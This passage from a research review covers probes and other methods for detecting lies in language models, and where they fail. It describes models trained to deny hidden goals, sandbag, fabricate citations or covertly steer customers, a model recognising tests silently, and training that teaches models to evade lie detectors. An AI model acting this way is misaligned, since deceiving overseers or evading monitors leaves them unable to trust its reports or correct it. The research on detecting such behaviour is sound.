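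CCS and PCA each closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Unsupervised methods are meant to be able to train on questions nobody can label as well, but when the researchers trained on all the questions, including Bob's, CCS closed only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%. On Mistral-7B, mixing at least ten phrasings of each question reduced the share of the gap that CCS closed from 67% to roughly zero, while the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

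So the models still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, and probes trained on labelled examples could often find them. This is better evidence for lie detection than accuracy on ordinary questions. But the probes' accuracy depended on the choice of layer, and in later layers they sometimes learned to predict what the model would say instead of what was true. The models had also been trained to make mistakes according to a rule, and had no reason to hide the right answer.

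Mallen and colleagues also tested a detector that learns what the probes' outputs across all layers normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual, without trying to find the right answer. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector could warn people not to trust an answer, but an unusual pattern does not necessarily mean the model is lying.

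### Training on a model's own labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2025 paper by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, describes a method that trains a model on its own labels instead of reading its activations. The method favours labels that reflect a single concept that is coherent according to the model. It matched training on the correct labels in three benchmarks. The researchers also used the method to train a chat assistant, and another Anthropic model rated its replies above those of a version trained with human supervision.

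The method still works only if the concept is prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. The method also has no way to distinguish what the model believes from a widespread human opinion that is equally coherent.

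In February 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reported a broader test of CCS, PCA, probes trained on easy labelled questions, and several prompting methods, all on Llama 3.1 models. One prompting method repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. Earlier work had found that this method produced labels about as accurate as those from Wen's method while using far fewer resources.

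The researchers took pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and changed one solution in each pair, chosen at random. They added a character who agreed with it, gave it extra punctuation or rewrote it in a different tense. Performance fell most with the changes that were most prominent to the model, such as the character's agreement. On a dataset of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt was about their accuracy.

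They also trained the methods on sets of computer commands in which 99% or all of the commands were safe, since real data may contain few examples of malicious behaviour. Imbalance is a particular problem for CCS, as *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had reported. If "Yes" is the right answer to every question, all the "Yes" texts are correct, and subtracting their average removes the signal for correctness along with the effect of the word "Yes". A lie detector trained on the output of a mostly honest model could have the same problem.

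A third test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, to see whether the methods would make confident predictions only on the maths. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding labelled easy questions to unsupervised training, helped only partially.

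## Tests of honesty probes on models that lie

Contrast-Consistent Search uses no labels, but researchers studying lies can often get labels by having a model lie about something they can check, as Shulman suggested. They can then train a supervised probe to tell these lies from honest answers, hoping that it will also recognise lies the model wasn't asked to tell, about things nobody can check.

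The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained a linear probe on pairs of texts containing the same simple fact. One text began with the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaced "an honest person" with "a deceptive person". As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team inserted the facts as the model's replies, rather than having the model write them, and left out the activations for the last few words. The probe might see "The blue whale is the" but not "largest", so it has to learn from the effect of the instruction rather than from whether the statement is true.

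Goldowsky-Dill et al. tested the probe on situations very different from the factual pairs it was trained on. In these tests, the model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, or played characters who lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that it caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

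### What the probe may have learned

Jayabahu uses a simple game to show how a probe can score well without learning to detect the truth. The prompt tells a model that an access flag is set to 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

| User | True answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
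| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where they expect the model to be honest, the true answer and the answer they expect the model to give are the same in every example, so the probe may learn either one. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In conversations with rivals, the two answers are always opposite, so a probe that ranks one correctly ranks the other backwards, and its AUROCs for the two always add up to one.

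Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, until it lied to every rival. The model's final-layer activations in conversations with rivals still contained the true answer, which a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals detected with an AUROC of 1.000. On the same activations, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the true answer and 0.994 for the expected answer. Its low score for the true answer is therefore not evidence that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

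The second probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison does not show how much separating the two answers helped. Because the prompt stated the flag's value, the probe may also have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief. Still, the experiment shows that a very low score does not prove the information is gone. A perfect score on honest conversations also does not prove that a probe detects the truth. On one version of the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, two probes both scored perfectly on conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

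Goldowsky-Dill's training pairs include deceptive instructions, so they avoid this problem. But the label always matches the instruction, so the probe may learn to recognise the effect of a particular wording instead of deception in general. To test how much the wording matters, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the words from which they took activations. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. The wording should have mattered far less if every probe had found the same representation of deception.

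With Goldowsky-Dill's original wording, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on Gemma across ten datasets. It scored 0.984 when the prompt explicitly told the model to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.518 when the model deliberately underperformed. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697.

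The best single wording averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets, compared with 0.797 when the researchers picked the best wording for each dataset after seeing the results. They recommend that developers choose a probe for the kind of deception they are worried about, which is sensible but requires knowing what kind of lie to expect.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar problem with a Mistral model. They tested probes on four kinds of lie, including denying knowledge of a user's gender and of how to do something dangerous. A standard linear probe trained on other data had an average AUROC of 0.47, while probes trained separately on each kind of lie averaged 0.93. So the activations usually contained information that separated lies from honest answers, but a probe trained on other lies often missed it. Training with labels therefore does not remove the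 weakness that Farquhar and colleagues found in unsupervised probes, which is that they follow the most prominent feature.

### The shortage of reliable labels

Better training data would help only if researchers could label it correctly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, which are ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In strategic deception, an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda all work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-authored Goldowsky-Dill's paper.

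Something that looks like strategic deception may be only a reflex. Smith and his co-authors give the example of a dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it stops whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. A detector that works on this model might fail on one that plans its deception, and vice versa.

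Role-playing makes labelling even harder. Language models rarely deceive people unprompted, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage lying. One MASK prompt makes the model a member of Joe Biden's campaign staff and has a voter ask whether Biden kept a promise. A false answer could be deception or just role-playing.

Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe. A researcher might label an answer as a lie because the model contradicts it in another conversation, even though the answer was honest in context. For the same reason, it is unclear what the reversed truth direction in Lampinen's opposite-day experiment means.

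Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements the model believes are false, without trying to establish intent. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, train models to deceive, or collect deception that occurs naturally. They could also hope that detectors trained on simple lies will work on complex ones. Smith and colleagues think each approach is valuable but insufficient alone. Even detecting falsehoods requires knowing what a model believes, and written reasoning may become less informative in future models. Their argument means that high scores on doubtful examples are weak evidence that existing probes detect strategic deception, though it does not show that the probes fail to detect it.

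### The same denial from two models

The strongest reply so far comes from FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set aside deceptive intent and try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood, and used about 153,000 of the transcripts to train their probes. In nearly all of them, the label depends only on the conversation or on well-known facts. For example, if a tool reports that a file is missing and the model then says it found the file, a reader can see that the model contradicted what it had just read.

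The researchers built about three quarters of the dataset by adding questions to existing conversations. After an honest or deceptive answer, the user might ask, "Did you answer accurately?", and the transcript continues with "Yes" or "No".

| First answer | Reply | Is the reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | Yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive | No | No |

Neither the word "Yes" nor the honesty of the first answer is enough to predict the label. This design makes it harder for a probe to learn one of those features instead of learning to detect lies, the kind of shortcut Jayabahu describes.

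The researchers then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. One, for example, fabricates citations when answering questions about AI safety. If it denies having this goal, it is lying, but a model with a different hidden goal could truthfully say the same thing.

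In the clearest test, two models each denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so the transcripts had the same structure and the text offered no clue which denial was false. The probe used the models' activations, which differed because the models had been trained differently. It separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At one threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

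Belief is the most natural explanation for the difference, but the activations could also differ because one model is more familiar with the goal. The researchers follow each denial with "Did you respond truthfully?" and measure how much the probe's score changes between the replies "Yes" and "No", so the effect of familiarity would cancel out if it raised both scores equally.

The probe was less reliable on some of the other models. Its AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on one trained to underperform at maths. When the researchers put an example of that model's hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal of underperforming.

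Another model secretly steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials of this goal to business customers at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers say the model may, in a sense, believe it has no hidden goal when talking to free users. If so, the probe is working correctly, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would still miss the goal.

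Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on lies that they had not trained a model to tell. They put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, which sometimes repeat official falsehoods and sometimes answer truthfully. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe they tried had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Another AI decided which answers were false, so counting those answers as lies assumes that the models had learned the correct ones.

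Together, these results are much better evidence that probes can detect what a model believes than accuracy on ordinary questions is. An earlier study by Alan Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, including seven of the eight models used here, so more varied training data and larger probes seem to have solved part of the problem.

However, most of the transcripts in the dataset are artificial, and only 5.5% contain written reasoning. The method also covers only falsehoods, so the probes are not designed to detect deception that relies on leaving out an important fact or choosing true statements that give the wrong impression. The results don't establish whether any of the models was deceiving strategically, which Smith and his co-authors would want to know.

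### How many flags would be correct

Even if a detector catches 94% of lies with a 3% false-alarm rate, most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose a model makes 10,000 statements and 1 in 100 is a lie. The detector catches 94 of the 100 lies, but it also flags 3% of the 9,900 honest statements, or 297. Only 94 of its 391 flags, about 24%, are correct.

The proportion depends heavily on how common lies are. The table assumes the same detector and 10,000 statements each time.

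| Share of statements that are lies | Lies caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 940 | 270 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 94 | 297 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 9 | about 300 | 3% |

AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it compares one lie with one honest statement at a time, no matter how rare lies are. Goldowsky-Dill's reported rates would give better results, since about half the flags would be correct if 1 statement in 100 were a lie. A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if people or other tools check what it flags, because 391 statements are easier to check than 10,000. But a flag alone would be weak evidence that a model lied. The rates in ordinary use could also differ from those in the test, because ordinary conversations are more varied than denials of a hidden goal.

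### Probing compared with asking

Probes also have to be judged against simpler methods. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared several methods at Anthropic, using five settings in which versions of Claude lie. In one, Claude answers multiple-choice questions correctly but gives wrong answers once the user implies that they want to cause harm. In another, it follows encrypted instructions but denies knowing about them. The researchers did not train any method on labelled examples from these settings, because developers will not have labels for the lies that matter most.

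Showing the model a transcript and asking whether it contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82. When the researchers first used unrelated examples to train the model to be honest, and also prompted it for honesty, the average rose to 0.88. Similar methods also reduced lying. Training raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%.

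Probing did worse in early tests, and the researchers dropped it. They repeated Goldowsky-Dill et al.'s method on Claude Haiku 3.5 and tested it on lies told while role-playing. It reached an AUROC of 0.696, compared with the 0.964 that Goldowsky-Dill et al. reported on Llama 3.3 70B. The best variation reached 0.816.

Wang and colleagues say that probes might improve with more work. They also found a feature inside Claude Haiku 3.5 that represents the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. A detector based on this feature was perfectly accurate on the questions about causing harm. So reading activations can work very well on a particular kind of lie, even if a general probe does not.

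On the eight models with hidden goals, the main probe in *Telling FIBS* detected lies about as well as asking the model whether it had answered truthfully. The probe's median AUROC was 0.908. The median was 0.913 for the asking method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying the lie. Probes should have more of an advantage with a model that also lies when asked about its lies. Wang and his co-authors did not train their models to do this, so their comparison may make asking look more effective than it would be with such a model.

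Researchers can also translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Claude to describe activations and another to reconstruct them from the descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions can be wrong, but in a test of destructive coding they suggested that Claude recognised it was being tested in 16% of cases, without ever saying so.

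Shulman proposed testing whether models learn to fool a detector during training. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the constraints on training.
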